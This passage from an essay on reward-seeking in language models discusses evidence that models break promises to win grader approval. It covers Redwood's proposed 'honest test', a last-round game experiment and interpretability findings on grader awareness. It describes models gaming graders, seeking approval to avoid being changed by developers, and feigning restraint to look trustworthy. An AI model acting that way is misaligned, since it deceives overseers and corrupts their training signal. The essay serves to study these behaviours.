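Training on documents avoids this problem only if the model believes them. The researchers used other AI models to search about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt, checked the most suspicious ones themselves, and found one in which the model questioned whether the information was true. But this search could find only doubts that a model had written down. The researchers expect that more capable models may realize that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

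A model may also seek reward in some settings, such as tasks that resemble its training, and not in others. Most of the measurements come from short programming tasks, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. We can therefore infer very little from the 87% figure about how the same checkpoint would respond to a request for medical advice.

### Approval as an end and as a means

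A model might break its promise because it wants the grader's approval for its own sake, or because it thinks a low score would lead developers to change it. Either way, it will break the promise when it believes the grader rewards task completion and keep it when it believes the grader rewards honesty. Both cases meet the definition of reward-seeking, and the grader gap cannot show whether the desire for approval is ultimate or instrumental.

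To distinguish a model that wants present reward from one that wants later influence, we would need a situation in which approval isn't useful for anything else. Redwood Research describes one possibility, which it calls an honest test. Developers give a model full control of its own training inside a sealed computer system and tell it truthfully what they are doing. A model that cares only about its present reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects developers to withdraw it afterwards. A model that wants influence later has a reason to restrain itself to appear trustworthy.

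This test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who interrupt or retrain models that accept it will teach later models not to. Even if the model believes it, the test may not show whether the model cares about the total reward for a task or only about the reward that follows its present action. Most language model training gives a single reward at the end, so both motives lead to the same choices.

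Researchers can also test whether a model avoids something only for the sake of later rewards by removing the chance to earn them. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports an experiment in which models faced various threats in a game, and some learned that the current round was the last. A model that avoided a threat only to protect its performance in later rounds should then have stopped avoiding it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept responding as before, and Claude models responded more strongly. GPT-5's response to losing some of its abilities was no longer statistically significant, which the paper treats as partial support for an instrumental motive. But the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, which is weak evidence that knowing the round was the last made any difference. Combining such a design with documents about a grader would be a natural next step, but nobody seems to have done so.

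### Approval without pleasure

Even if a sound test showed that a model wanted approval for its own sake, the model would be aiming at a fact about the grader, not a feeling of its own. People can also want approval without wanting the pleasure of it, as when a novelist hopes that readers will admire her books after her death. A model that breaks a promise for a high score resembles a hedonist of the future because it acts for a reward it expects, but it can want the score without expecting to enjoy it.

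The researchers measured loops, quotation marks and broken promises. A model that felt nothing could have produced the same results if it had the same beliefs about its grader and acted on them in the same way. The rat experiments didn't prove that rats felt pleasure either, but rats' brains resemble those of people, who can say what they enjoy. We have no comparable reason to think that a high score pleases a language model.

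Looking inside the network doesn't close this gap either. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic, which monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In another model, Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they weakened its influence, the model behaved differently and, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, earned less reward. This is stronger evidence that thoughts about a grader can affect what a model does than the model's written reasoning is. However, a representation of a grader is no more a feeling than a representation of a maze is. Asking the model whether it enjoys a high score wouldn't help much, because it has read many descriptions of people enjoying success and could produce another whether or not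 it felt anything.
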